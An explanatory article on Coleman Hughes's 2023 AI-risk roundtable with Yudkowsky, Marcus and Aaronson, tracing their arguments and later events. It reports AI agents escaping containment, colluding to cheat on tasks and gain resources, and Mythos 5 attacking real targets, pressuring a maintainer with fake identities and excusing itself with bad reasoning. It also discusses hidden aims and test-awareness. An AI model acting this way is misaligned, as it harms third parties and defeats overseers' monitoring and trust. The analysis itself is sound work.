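# Coleman Hughes and the 2023 AI risk roundtable with Yudkowsky, Marcus and Aaronson

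## Who is Coleman Hughes, and how did the roundtable come about?

Coleman Hughes, born in 1996, is an American writer and podcast host known for arguing that people and governments should treat individuals without regard to race. On 28 July 2023 he released "Will AI Destroy Us?", an episode of his podcast, Conversations with Coleman, with guests Eliezer Yudkowsky, Gary Marcus and Scott Aaronson. Hughes, an outsider to the field of AI, asked the questions. Yudkowsky expected advanced AI to kill everyone unless the world stopped building it. Marcus thought that unlikely but feared smaller disasters, and Aaronson declined to forecast and wanted more research.

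### A writer on race and public policy

Hughes grew up in Montclair, New Jersey, studied jazz trombone for a time at the Juilliard School and graduated in philosophy from Columbia University in 2020. *Coleman Hughes*, a Heterodox Academy author page from his student years, lists work in the Columbia Spectator, the British Spectator and the online magazine Quillette. Aaronson, one of the roundtable's guests, published a transcript of it in his blog post *Will AI Destroy Us?*, where he says he knew Hughes's name from "many thoughtful essays" in Quillette and elsewhere.

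In June 2019, while still an undergraduate, Hughes testified against reparations for slavery before a US House subcommittee. He argued that paying them would divide the country and make it harder to build the coalitions that could solve the problems Black Americans face now. The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank in New York, made him a fellow in May 2020, and he became a contributing editor of its magazine, City Journal. He no longer holds either post.

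Race was still Hughes's main subject when he turned to AI. In April 2023 he gave a talk at the TED conference defending color blindness, the view that race should play no part in how people treat one another or in public policy. Some TED staff tried to stop the talk's release, and Hughes reluctantly agreed to a moderated debate to accompany it. His first book, *The End of Race Politics* (2024), made the same case at length. PBS's *Coleman Hughes* describes him as a critic of affirmative action and diversity programs who prefers measures based on class.

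The podcast was running by 2020. In 2023 Hughes funded it with advertisements and subscriptions, and subscribers got each episode a week early. The Free Press, the online news and opinion company that Bari Weiss founded, relaunched it in June 2025. In *A New Free Press Podcast That Will Change How You Think*, Weiss (2025) recommended Hughes for his clarity on thorny topics. She listed race, diversity programs, assisted death and the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, but not AI.

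Hughes still hosts the show, and The Free Press' *Coleman Hughes* also lists him as a columnist on race, public policy and applied ethics. Since January 2026 he has also had a television role, which came about through a change of ownership. Paramount, which owns the broadcaster CBS, bought The Free Press and in October 2025 hired Weiss, as Axios' *Bari Weiss adds new podcasters and writers as CBS contributors* (2026) recounts. CBS News (2026), with Weiss as editor-in-chief, then announced 19 new contributors, and TV Insider's *CBS News* lists Hughes among them. As of November 2026 he is also a visiting professor at the University of Austin, a young private college with no connection to the University of Texas at Austin, where Aaronson teaches.

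Hughes was not an authority on AI. He had a philosophy degree and several years of experience interviewing experts, and he mentioned in his first question that he used ChatGPT every day.

### Summer 2023

OpenAI had released GPT-4, then its most capable model, only that March. ChatGPT, the company's chat service, had spread faster than almost anyone in the field expected. Hughes opened by pointing to the letters that experts and chief executives had been signing about AI policy. One of them, which Marcus called "the pause letter", had asked for a six-month halt to training stronger systems. Aaronson found it historically striking that the heads of almost all the major AI organizations were asking governments to regulate them.

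Podcasts had also taken up the question. Clearer Thinking's *Will AI destroy civilization in the near future?* (2023), an interview with Connor Leahy, head of the AI safety company Conjecture, came out on 22 June, five weeks before Hughes's episode. In the published description of Conversations with Coleman's *Will AI Destroy Us?* (2023), Hughes admits that the topic had been "beaten to death" on certain corners of the internet, but presents the mix of guests as new.

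Yudkowsky had co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that worked on AI safety long before the subject was popular, and his writings on rationality had a wide following. He had recently called in TIME magazine for a halt to AI development. He had also defended his view for four hours in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, who, according to Dwarkesh Podcast's *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, spent the time looking for reasons why AI might not kill everyone.

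Marcus, a cognitive scientist and entrepreneur, had written *Kluge* and *Rebooting AI* and was a persistent critic of the AI systems then getting the most attention. He had just testified to the US Senate beside Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. He told the roundtable that, at the hearing, Altman had backed his proposal for an international AI agency.

Aaronson was a theoretical computer scientist celebrated for his work on quantum computing. He was about a year into a two-year stint at OpenAI, on leave from the University of Texas at Austin, where he was looking for ways to hide a statistical signal in a model's output so that others could tell a machine had written it. (Hughes introduced him as chair of the computer science department, which he was not. UT Austin's *Members of Graduate Studies Committees* gives his title as Schlumberger Centennial Chair in Computer Sciences, an endowed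 professorship. Don Fussell ran the department, and Aaronson was glad of it.)

Aaronson's employer, OpenAI, made the models under discussion, which is relevant to weighing his remarks. He did not hide the connection, which Hughes mentioned in the introduction and Marcus brought up again in passing.

### Why these three, and why "roundtable"

Hughes did not explain on air how he had picked his guests, beyond calling them three of the best people in the world for the subject. Aaronson guesses that Hughes wanted the three most divergent worldviews he could find among people who agreed that AI could go catastrophically wrong and that talking about this was not merely a "distraction" from the harm AI was already doing. His guess fits the discussion, in which each pair of guests sometimes sided against the third.

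In his introduction, Hughes described a continuing public argument between people who fear that AI will end the world and people who think such fears are overblown. None of the guests fully belonged to the second group. Marcus came closest, but he agreed that the field had a real and neglected problem. No one represented the critics who regard talk of extinction as a distraction, either. Near the end, Aaronson observed that all three guests agreed the problem was important, but that agreement partly reflected who had been invited.

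The episode's full title calls it an "AI Virtual Roundtable", which describes it better than "debate". Hughes set no motion, assigned no sides or time limits, and took no vote. He had taken part in a debate in 2020, when he argued over reparations with the economist Julianne Malveaux on the podcast of the Munk Debates, a Canadian debating series. The roundtable let guests speak more freely. Marcus remarked that in several debates he had had to argue that GPT-4 did more harm than good, and then told Hughes and the others that nobody really knew. A debater assigned that side would find that hard to admit. The looser format also let the speakers drop disagreements before settling them.

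Everyone joined remotely. Aaronson wrote after the release that Hughes had set up the meeting a month earlier, which would put the recording around the end of June or the start of July. The episode runs one hour and 31 minutes in the Conversations with Coleman listing, and copies with advertisements are about five minutes longer.

### The vocabulary

Almost everything the four men said about existing AI concerned large language models, which are systems such as GPT-4 that a company trains to predict text and then adjusts to answer requests. The training produces enormous arrays of numbers, not rules that an engineer could read, which is why Yudkowsky said that AIs are "grown more than built". Aaronson described the main method of adjustment, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Hundreds of contractors rated tens of thousands of a model's outputs on whether they were helpful,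 were offensive, or gave dangerous medical advice or instructions for a bomb. OpenAI then used the ratings to change how the model behaved.

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what people want. Marcus described the difficulty as programming a system to do X and having it do X′, which is "kind of like X but not exactly". This gap is a nuisance in a weak system, and the roundtable participants argued about how bad it becomes in a very strong one. Hughes pointed out that people also use the word "alignment" more loosely, for whether a technology such as the smartphone does more good than harm.

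Two terms describe how capable an AI is. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can handle new problems across many fields about as flexibly as a human. Marcus stressed the ability to handle new problems. He said AlphaZero, a program that plays certain board games superbly, did not qualify as AGI because it can do nothing else, and GPT-4 did not qualify because it still made illegal chess moves after being trained on the rules and a great many games. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human at nearly every mental task. Aaronson said that GPT was already a superintelligence "in some ways", since it could converse on more subjects than any person alive, but he added that it fell short of people in other ways. It was therefore nowhere near meeting the stricter definition, which requires superiority at nearly every mental task.

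Marcus took care to distinguish extinction risk, the chance that AI kills everyone, from the risk of a catastrophe that people survive. He took seriously the danger of an accidental nuclear war, set off by misinformation and by machines that people had trusted with too much power, but classed it as a catastrophe. Extinction would also require the deaths of people in Antarctica and of those who happened to resist whatever disease was killing the rest.

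### How far to trust the transcript

Most readers will come across the roundtable through the transcript on Aaronson's blog. He used a script to collect YouTube's automatic subtitles, had GPT-4 turn them into readable dialogue, and corrected the result by hand. In the first few comments, readers pointed out that the transcript credited Marcus with a passage Hughes spoke and misspelled *Kluge* as "Cluj". Aaronson fixed both errors.

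Podchaser, a podcast database, has an automatic transcript of the same episode of Conversations with Coleman, which can be used to check the first text. It has time stamps but no speakers' names. It also has many mistakes, such as calling Aaronson a "theoretical commander" at one point, but they are mostly different from those in the first text, and the two texts agree on the substance of what each man argued.

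The two versions differ in a few places that matter. In Aaronson's version, Yudkowsky describes the treaty he wanted and says better algorithms would let people train more powerful AIs "using lessons", where the sentence breaks off. The automatic text has "using less compute" (computing power), which is surely right, because he was explaining why the treaty's limit on training might have to come down over time. A little earlier, Aaronson's version has Yudkowsky say "I think it's cool" just before he calls the same thing lethal. The automatic text has only the second remark. The first is so inconsistent with everything else he said that anyone who wants to quote it should check the recording.

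Elsewhere the edited version is clearly better. Yudkowsky complained that younger researchers work on small problems because they can solve them, but the automatic text changes "can" to "can't", which reverses his point. The editing also cut some substance, though. Aaronson imagined a future GPT-9 helping people hold off a dangerous GPT-10, and the automatic text includes his remark that, "by assumption", GPT-9 was not destroying the world. Much of his argument depends on that assumption, but it is missing from his own transcript.

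Yudkowsky said it would not much surprise him if, in 2025, there were language models that no longer made things up. In Aaronson's version, Marcus replies that it would surprise him. The automatic captions include Yudkowsky's forecast but not Marcus's reply. Such captions tend to drop a few words when one person speaks over another, and these also omit Yudkowsky's interjection "On the first try?", although Marcus's next words plainly respond to it. Marcus's reply is therefore probably genuine, but Aaronson's version is the only written evidence for it.

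The editing changes Hughes the most. In the text of the Conversations with Coleman audio, he often moderates in small ways that Aaronson's version leaves out or smooths over: he says "hold on," asks to interject, or starts a question and gives it up so that Aaronson can speak. At one point, when several people are talking at once, someone who must be Hughes says he hasn't heard from Scott for a while and gives him the floor. On the blog, Hughes seems to wait for a gap and then ask a finished question, while in the rougher text he sometimes has to interrupt to get a turn.

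## What did Yudkowsky, Marcus and Aaronson each argue?

The guests judged the danger differently largely because they disagreed about whether intelligence brings goals with it and whether people would survive a first serious failure and learn from it. Aaronson has since changed his view the most of the three, moving closer to Yudkowsky's.

### Yudkowsky's argument in five steps

Yudkowsky agreed with Hughes that ChatGPT would probably kill nobody. His worry was that engineers would keep making models more capable for as long as the models seemed harmless. He made his argument in pieces over the whole conversation, and put in order from Aaronson's transcript it runs like this:

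1. Engineers grow AIs by training and do not understand the result, so they cannot choose what a system ends up wanting.
2. Training a system to be more capable tends to give it goals, even if nobody trains it to have any.
3. Those goals will not include human survival, because nobody knows how to put that in.
4. A system much smarter than humanity then kills people as a side effect. It wants the space and resources they use, or wants to stop them building a rival AI, or builds so many power plants that the Earth's surface becomes too hot to live on.
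5. Nobody gets a second try, because the first serious mistake leaves no one to learn from it.

Yudkowsky called the outcome a certainty "on the present tech", unless his whole model of the problem was wrong. He thought people would probably solve the problem if they had 50 years and unlimited retries. His argument therefore depends heavily on the fifth step, which Marcus and Aaronson spent much of their time discussing.

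Yudkowsky made the case at length in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which he wrote with Nate Soares, the president of MIRI. The book says, with the same condition he set in 2023, that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques" (quoted in Lawfare's review). *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), a statement Yudkowsky co-wrote, also argues that AI progress will not stop at the human level, which the roundtable mostly took for granted. One of its examples is the board game Go, where AI went within about a year from never winning a match against the weakest human professionals to never losing one against the best.

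### Does intelligence bring goals with it?

Marcus objected to the second step. He said there was "a lot of anthropomorphization" in the talk of machines wanting things, and that AIs had so far shown no wants beyond what people program into them.

Yudkowsky answered by comparing training to evolution. Natural selection rewarded only reproductive success, yet it produced animals that want many things, because an animal that wants something is better at getting it. He argued that training similarly selects for ability, so it should also favor systems that pursue aims. The comparison also supports his third step. People ended up wanting things that went along with reproduction in their ancestors' world, which is not the same as wanting to reproduce, as the popularity of contraception shows.

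He also made a stronger claim, that "wanting comes from the same place as intelligence itself", and appealed to expected utility theory. In that theory, an agent gives each possible outcome *o* a score *U(o)* and chooses the action *a* that maximizes the sum of *P(o | a) × U(o)* over all outcomes, where *P(o | a)* is the probability of the outcome given the action. Good planning needs accurate probabilities, but without the scores a planner has no reason to prefer one plan to another. A system that plans very well must therefore rank outcomes, and Yudkowsky calls that ranking "wanting".

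This works better for systems that act than for systems that only predict. A weather model can estimate probabilities very well without preferring sunshine. The reviewer in Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* accuses Yudkowsky and Soares of smuggling their conclusion into the definition of intelligence, and the complaint has some force: if intelligence means skill at steering toward outcomes, an intelligent machine has goals by definition. But AI companies have made the point less academic by building systems that act. In an anniversary post named after the book, Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describe how coding agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI Codex came to automate software tasks that take hours. (So8res is Soares's username.)

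Marcus also said that most human super-geniuses do not achieve all that much, and that he could not see why a brilliant machine would set out to annihilate anyone. Yudkowsky replied that it could do so without malice, because keeping humans alive would not be the best way to get whatever it wanted.

Aaronson later raised a doubt about which goals a capable system would have. Yudkowsky and Soares rely on the orthogonality thesis, the claim that any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. In a 2025 blog post on a draft of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Aaronson writes that he does not know whether the thesis holds in the sense that will matter in practice. In the comments, he gives a human example of the thesis, the belief that having a PhD does not make a person less likely to become a Nazi. He is skeptical of strong forms of the thesis, but calls it a huge question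 without an obvious answer. If greater understanding did tend to make a mind more decent, the third step would weaken even if the second were true.

### Marcus: foolish machines with too much power

Marcus did not doubt that machines would become smarter than people, but said it could take 10, 50 or 100 years, possibly a thousand. In 2023 he was alarmed by how much people were letting poor systems do. He said GPT-4 did not understand the consequences of its actions, yet AutoGPT, a program that let it work through tasks by itself, could already go on the internet, write source code and open files. Microsoft had also kept Sydney, the chatbot in its Bing search engine, running after it behaved very strangely. Marcus had expected the company to withdraw it for a while, and saw its decision as a reminder that companies could do as they liked.

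So Marcus could expect a catastrophe without expecting a superintelligence. He wanted machines that have values and work out what their actions will lead to. He called Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics "way too simple" for this, but a place to start talking. When he asked why nobody could hard-code a rule against annihilating the human species, Yudkowsky answered, "We don't know how." Marcus agreed, and thought the outcome depended on whether researchers would solve that problem before somebody built the smart machines.

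Yudkowsky and Marcus both thought that AlphaGo, the Go program, was far easier to control than GPT-4, and that alignment was falling behind. Yudkowsky said that if the field continued in a straight line, everyone would die. Marcus said he would almost accept that for the sake of argument, but asked whether it had to continue in a straight line.

Marcus drew hope from the history of biology. In the early 1900s nearly every biologist thought genes were proteins. Once Oswald Avery's experiments had shown otherwise, scientists quickly worked out how DNA carries information. Marcus thought alignment research was similarly stuck on large language models, and might move fast once researchers looked elsewhere. But the story is less comforting than he made it sound, because biologists had held on to their mistake for decades by the time Avery published in 1944, and Yudkowsky disputed that humanity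 has that long.

### Aaronson: something to study at last

Aaronson was confident that AI would transform civilization but agnostic about almost everything else. He could imagine AI in 2043 replacing humanity with something better, keeping people as pets, or still helping them like a much stronger ChatGPT. He didn't choose among these because twenty years earlier he would have been wrong about much of what AI could do by 2023, and he thought nearly everyone else would have been too.

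Aaronson had known Yudkowsky's views since about 2006. He saw no principle that ruled them out, but could not see what anyone was supposed to do about them. Researchers then had neither powerful AIs to experiment on nor a mathematical theory of how such systems would behave. By 2023 they had the AIs, though still not the theory, and could test an idea and find out that it was wrong. Aaronson found it ironic that he had grown more hopeful about alignment over the same few years that Yudkowsky had grown much less so.

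Yudkowsky argued that even if research could make progress, it could not make enough in time. Aaronson had no real answer to this, and said he did not know how long the work would take.

### Is there only one try?

Marcus wondered whether people could give smart machines some moral basis, and Yudkowsky asked, "On the first try?" Marcus replied that he expected more than one attempt. He proposed learning from weaker systems and simulations first, as biologists learn from simple organisms. He also suggested studying human sociopaths, who are often bright and do not share most people's values. Yudkowsky asked what strategy an honest person with an IQ of 70 could invent to defeat a sociopath with an IQ of 130. Marcus said that plenty of people with IQs of 150 could work on the problem together. That is a fair answer for an AI somewhat cleverer than any one person, but it does not help much against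 one cleverer than all of them together. Yudkowsky's point was that lessons from the weaker AI might not apply to the stronger one, particularly if AIs learned to hide their aims.

Aaronson responded that people would already have GPT-9 to help them against a dangerous GPT-10. Yudkowsky asked why GPT-9 would side with humans instead of with GPT-10. Aaronson conceded that it might not, but denied that anyone could be sure, and called Yudkowsky's certainty "the one place where I really get off the train". Both he and Marcus agreed that humanity is doomed if there really is just one try.

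The remaining question was whether serious failures would come early enough for people to survive them and learn from them. Some have now happened. Yudkowsky and colleagues recount that AI agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May 2026 and soon reached the internet. In July they were hacking other companies, and in a similar incident an Anthropic system manipulated people. OpenAI gave a partial account at the end of July, and outsiders learned in August that things had been much worse.

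These episodes favor Marcus and Aaronson on one point, since AIs misbehaved badly while people could still stop them. They are less encouraging about GPT-9, because groups of agents coordinated to cheat on tasks and to get resources and internet access. An AI will not necessarily side with humans against other AIs. Yudkowsky had also allowed in 2023 that an AI might make an early bid for power and fail, and he said the right lesson would be to "shut the whole thing down". OpenAI drew a milder lesson. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped a training environment, but still means to build smarter ones.

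### A treaty, an agency and the fear of air strikes

Yudkowsky wanted an international treaty that would put every chip capable of training AI in licensed, monitored data centers. It would forbid training anything more powerful than GPT-4, and that limit might later have to be lowered. He argued that the ban had to cover the whole world because a superintelligence anywhere would be "everyone's last problem". If North Korea stole a shipment of chips and built its own data center, the signatories would have to be ready to destroy it with conventional weapons. Without that threat, he argued, countries would refuse to sign for fear of giving someone else the advantage.

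Yudkowsky did not want people to give up on technology. He was happy for research to continue on systems at GPT-4's level, and he still hoped that humanity would settle other galaxies, preferably after using biological AI tools to make people smarter. In the book, he and Soares go further than he did on the podcast, proposing to forbid anyone from owning more than eight of the most advanced chips of 2024 without international monitoring.

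Aaronson was not ready to endorse air strikes on data centers. He could imagine a threat so imminent that he would support intervention, but he worried about causing one catastrophe while trying to prevent another, and air strikes were an obvious way to do that. The safety of Yudkowsky's plan depends on the other side's willingness to back down, and some of the countries that might defy a treaty have nuclear weapons.

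Marcus placed himself between them. He too thought it was not the time to bomb data centers, but he wanted governments to start drafting treaties at once, while the stakes were low. He had promoted an international agency for AI in a TED talk and in The Economist. He admitted that it would not satisfy Yudkowsky and called it a "baby step". If countries could not coordinate on anything now, he said, they would not be prepared when they had to coordinate. He also worried that companies would capture their regulators, and noted that a recent OpenAI lobbying document did not entirely match what Altman had told the Senate.

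Altman has since asked for something stronger than coordination. In 2026 he and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called for an international body that could slow development of the most advanced AI if necessary, The Decoder reported. Then, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, proposed limiting how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Labs would have to show they had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold.

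OpenAI's proposal sounds like Yudkowsky's treaty, and it shares one of his motives, since OpenAI also fears that whoever is careful will fall behind. But Yudkowsky's limits might tighten over time, while Constantin explains that OpenAI's could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. Yudkowsky would count and watch chips, which are physical objects that inspectors can find, whereas OpenAI suggests measuring perplexity, or how well a finished model predicts text. Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check on the labs, or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules. In *People must remain in control of the future*, a short commentary on the proposal, Downes (2026) calls it a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is harsh, but the proposal does not stop any lab from training anything until somebody sets a numerical limit.

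The closer precursor to OpenAI's plan is an idea Marcus suggested at the roundtable. He said that perhaps nobody should build GPT-5, or at least GPT-6, until people could control versions of GPT-4 deliberately made malicious. Yudkowsky objected that a smart enough AI would know which answer its examiners wanted, pass the test and wipe out humanity anyway. Marcus agreed that passing wouldn't guarantee safety, but thought failing would be a good reason to stop. The same objection and partial defense apply to OpenAI's plan.

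### Two forecasts

Marcus was right to doubt that language models would stop making things up by 2025. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, invented facts less often than earlier models but still did it. *Can We Survive AI?* (Harris, 2025), a podcast episode from that September in which Yudkowsky and Soares discussed their book, also covered invented answers. This does little to weaken Yudkowsky's argument. He had said only that he would not be very surprised if models stopped making things up by then, and he used the example to argue that companies could fix such faults and still build something that killed everyone.

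Marcus also predicted that GPT-5 would not differ in kind from GPT-4 in the ways that mattered to Yudkowsky's argument. He was right about GPT-5 itself, which was more capable but did not escape human control. Yudkowsky had guessed that GPT-5 would not end the world, though he said he did not know. This was reassuring only briefly, because the escapes at OpenAI began nine months after GPT-5's release. Marcus had acknowledged that some qualitative change could make Yudkowsky's fears relevant. He said nobody had any clue what that change would be, which made it "a little bit dodgy" to carry on blindly.

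### Where they stand now

Yudkowsky's position has hardly changed, though he now argues it to a mass audience. Marcus also kept his view of language models. Days after GPT-5 came out, he wrote in his newsletter that it was late and overhyped, and that simply making such models bigger would not lead to AGI.

Aaronson changed his mind in stages, and in his 2025 post on the book he was still much less confident of doom than Yudkowsky and Soares. A large part of him protested that there must be practical bottlenecks to their scenario, in which self-replicating nanotechnology consumes the Earth's surface within hours or days. He still came away convinced that governments should be more cautious.

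By September 2026 Aaronson had gone further. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years earlier, skeptical computer scientists like him used to say to wake them up when AI agents broke out of containment and solved the great open problems of mathematics. Both had just happened. An OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. At the roundtable Aaronson had said that a year of trying had not produced one original scientific insight from GPT-4, and that he did not know whether to be disappointed or relieved. By 2026 he doubted that anyone would ever need him to prove a theorem again.

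Aaronson writes that Yudkowsky was right, and he himself was wrong, about the greatest challenge facing civilization in their lifetimes. He concedes which problem mattered most, but still sees "enormous uncertainty" about how things will turn out. He ends by urging mathematicians to work on alignment.

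## What did Hughes press the guests on, and what did his questions bring out?

Hughes had no position of his own to defend. He mostly asked whether AI was really any different from something familiar, such as a smartphone, a sport or a fraud. The fraud question was the best because it directly challenged Yudkowsky's claim that people get only one try, which events in 2026 have partly tested.

### Smartphones and ants

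About ten minutes into the Conversations with Coleman episode, Hughes pointed out that people had not fully aligned even the smartphone with their interests, since phones and social media had probably harmed the mental health of teenage girls. He contrasted this with what he called "capital 'A' alignment", the question of whether people are creating something that will view them like ants. He assumed all three guests worried about the everyday kind of harm, and he wanted to know how real the second kind was, because it can sound like science fiction.

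Yudkowsky gave the clearest answer. He thought social media had done a lot of damage to people's sanity. But if someone could guarantee that AI would do no worse, he would "plow ahead" and take the gains. He thought the drastic measures he proposed made sense only for a harm that nobody would survive.

Hughes then asked whether smaller safety projects were pointless if the end of the world was at stake. Drawing on 25 years in computer science, Aaronson said that when researchers cannot solve a huge problem, they break off smaller and smaller problems until they reach one they can solve. He admitted that there might not be time for this. His answer fairly describes how science usually advances, but it does not show that solutions for weak systems will add up to a solution for a superintelligence.

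### Athletes and teenagers

Hughes doubted that "artificial general intelligence" was a coherent idea. He imagined a machine with general athleticism, better than LeBron James at basketball and better than the world's best at curling, soccer and archery. He thought engineers would have to build each skill separately, then combine them in one robot without any skill impairing the others. He asked why intelligence should be pictured instead as a single knob that somebody turns up.

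Marcus agreed that intelligence has many dimensions, and said chimpanzees and crows might have their own kinds of general intelligence. Aaronson had a better answer, because he could point to what had happened with GPT. OpenAI had trained it by one method on most of the text of the open internet, and it could then write code, solve high-school word problems and compose poetry, although nobody had optimized it for any of these. Mathematical, verbal and comic ability might instead have turned out to be unrelated. He thought GPT-4 had more of this general ability than GPT-3, and GPT-3 more than GPT-2. Marcus interjected that GPT did none of these tasks all that reliably.

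When Yudkowsky said that GPT-4 was clearly dumber than an adult or even a teenager, Hughes replied, "That's not obvious to me." Marcus said that GPT-4 would memorize chess openings and manage about 15 moves, then fail once the game got far enough from its training data. Hughes thought his guests were cherry-picking. He said he would much rather have GPT's help than a smart 14-year-old's in writing an op-ed for The New York Times.

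Yudkowsky replied that people also prefer a calculator to another person when they have a sum to do. Hughes would do all the parts of the op-ed that were hard for GPT-4 and hand over some of the parts that were hard for him. This shows that the op-ed doesn't test who is smarter, but it doesn't establish that chess is a better test.

David Chudzicki, a reader of Aaronson's blog, twice in one day came across experts saying that chatbots can't play chess, and he published a post arguing that GPT-4 can. In the comments under the transcript, he called chess a neat example of the model's general reasoning and said it had surprised him at first. Others found that much depended on the prompt. According to *Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT played at a rating of around 1000 with the right prompt, about the level of a casual player.

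Stronger evidence came seven weeks after the episode. Carlini (2023) wrote in *Playing chess with large language models* that, until then, a machine learning model had to be built for games to be good at chess. Then OpenAI released GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, a general language model that played well. According to a note later added to *Chess as a case study*, it has a rating of 1800 to 2000, the level of a strong club player, and consistently makes legal moves.

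Marcus had described a different model, and he may have been right about how GPT-4 usually played. But he was using chess to argue that such systems never work out the rules from examples, and one of them soon played as though it had worked them out. He had also complained that outsiders could no longer test these models properly, because he suspected that the failures critics posted online ended up in the training data, which would make a later success hard to interpret too.

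To get past the examples, Yudkowsky said that humans are plainly more intelligent in general than chimpanzees, even if nobody can say exactly how to measure it. He expected people to argue for longer and longer over whether AI was still dumber than they were, and then for shorter and shorter periods over whether it was smarter. His case requires only that the difference be clear when the gap in intelligence is large, even if it is hard to judge when the gap is small.

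### Small frauds and large ones

Hughes's strongest challenge was an analogy with baldness. He pointed out that plucking a single hair never turns a man from not bald to bald, yet Yudkowsky seemed to treat an AI as either capable of killing everyone or not. Hughes expected an AI only slightly smarter than people to come first. It could perhaps kill five people at most, and then people would intervene and work out how to stop the next one.

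Yudkowsky said that by the same logic, nobody would ever steal a very large sum, because you could hand a person five dollars and, if he didn't steal it, trust him with a billion. Aaronson said that anyone who did steal a billion had probably been dishonest earlier in life, and that nobody had acted on it in time.

Hughes then improved his analogy by describing a series of fraudsters rather than a test of one thief. Somebody commits a ten-thousand-dollar fraud, and people build systems to prevent it. A somewhat smarter fraudster beats those systems, so people improve them, and eventually they are good enough to stop the billion-dollar fraud. In this version nobody has to trust the AI, because safety comes from defenders who get better with practice.

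Yudkowsky accepted that ability might grow gradually, but he said that at some point a system becomes smart enough to know "not to play its hand early" and cooperates until it thinks it can win. The only visible change at that point is that the small frauds stop, and the defenders may well conclude that their safeguards have worked. He made an exception for an AI that expected its successors to have different goals, which might act early or even warn people not to build them.

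Marcus saw no reason why a very smart machine had to be duplicitous. Hughes tried again later with the example of a baby that grows, skill by skill, into the smartest being that has ever lived. He was not sure that its parents would have to get everything right the first time. Yudkowsky thought they would, but gave them a decent chance of succeeding. He did not explain why their chances were decent, but the reason may be that a human child presumably starts with human motives, while an AI might not.

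Something much like Hughes's small fraud happened in July 2026. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was measuring their hacking skills on a simulated network. It had left internet access on and switched off the developers' safeguards against misuse. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, agents went beyond the test and acted against real people and organizations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of those runs involved its model Mythos 5, out of 43 that the model attempted. In the worst case, without being told to deceive anyone, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project and used fake identities to pressure the person in charge.

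Much of what followed fits Hughes's picture. The maintainer refused the code, and UK AISI found no resulting harm. AISI stopped the runs within an hour of the first alert, and has since tightened internet access and begun adding monitoring that can block an action as it happens. The model had also acted before it could win. But the activity went on for about three days before a general security alarm detected it, and AISI concedes that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

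People also have to notice a small fraud before they can learn from it. In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) described four other cases in which its models had gained unauthorized access to real systems. Anthropic had found three by searching about 141,000 records. It missed the fourth, from January, until August because its search had left out a set of records.

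UK AISI's own defenses had also fallen behind. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and admits it did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved. It now expects its staff to justify such access each time, and is searching its past tests for similar behavior that nobody caught. These are the better safeguards Hughes predicted, and they came after a failure small enough to learn from. Yudkowsky, however, had wanted a warning to end the work rather than make the testing safer.

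In October, AISI's researchers replayed the July incident in simulation (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). To the model's notes on its own progress, they added up to 16 pieces of information that the target was a real person with no part in the exercise. The more they added, the more often Mythos 5 answered, when asked separately, that an attack would harm someone real, but it attacked just as often. Even when the notes also contained an explicit instruction not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 trials. Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where they would say that attacking was harmful.

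Mythos 5 often justified itself with bad arguments that the target was simulated. For instance, it took a file written for AI coding assistants as a sign that the project's maintainer was an AI, though plenty of human programmers use such assistants. All the clearly invalid arguments the researchers found supported this convenient conclusion. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that this makes monitoring harder, because someone reading the model's reasoning may find an excuse where they should find a warning sign.

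A model that talks itself into a reckless attack is closer to Yudkowsky's "stupid enough to do it" than to the patient deception he described. A newer model, Opus 5.5, is more awkward for Hughes. It did not attack in these replays, but the researchers think that may be partly because it more often suspected that someone was testing its alignment. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree over whether training or awareness of the test explains the better behavior of newer models. Anthropic found that this sort of biased reasoning had decreased across its released models over time, though it could not trace Mythos 5's case to a single cause.

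Hughes was right that small failures would happen and that people would build defenses in response. Nobody knows yet whether those defenses will hold against a system that hides its aims, and good behavior in tests will become weaker evidence as models get better at recognizing tests.

### What if it cared about us?

Hughes reasoned that if extinction was plausible, perhaps the opposite was too. He asked what the world would look like with a superintelligence that deeply understood people and wanted them to be as happy as possible. Yudkowsky said it would wire up everyone's pleasure centers. Hughes explained that he meant something more like a parent's concern for a child. Marcus said he would rather have machines work on Alzheimer's, where the goal was harder to specify wrongly, and Yudkowsky replied that this did not need a superintelligence.

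Yudkowsky eventually gave the fullest answer. He said that if people had a textbook from 100 years in the future, containing the simple ideas that turn out to work, they could probably build a superintelligence that would do anything they could coherently describe. They could even point it at their own minds and tell it to figure out what they had meant to want. He thought such a future was physically possible, although nobody has that textbook now.

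Aaronson was sure that an AI able to kill everyone would not be boring. The same abilities could help with nuclear war or climate change if people solved alignment. He also wanted to know why the universe is quantum-mechanical and how to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and said of learning the answers, "If it's to be by AI, then fine."

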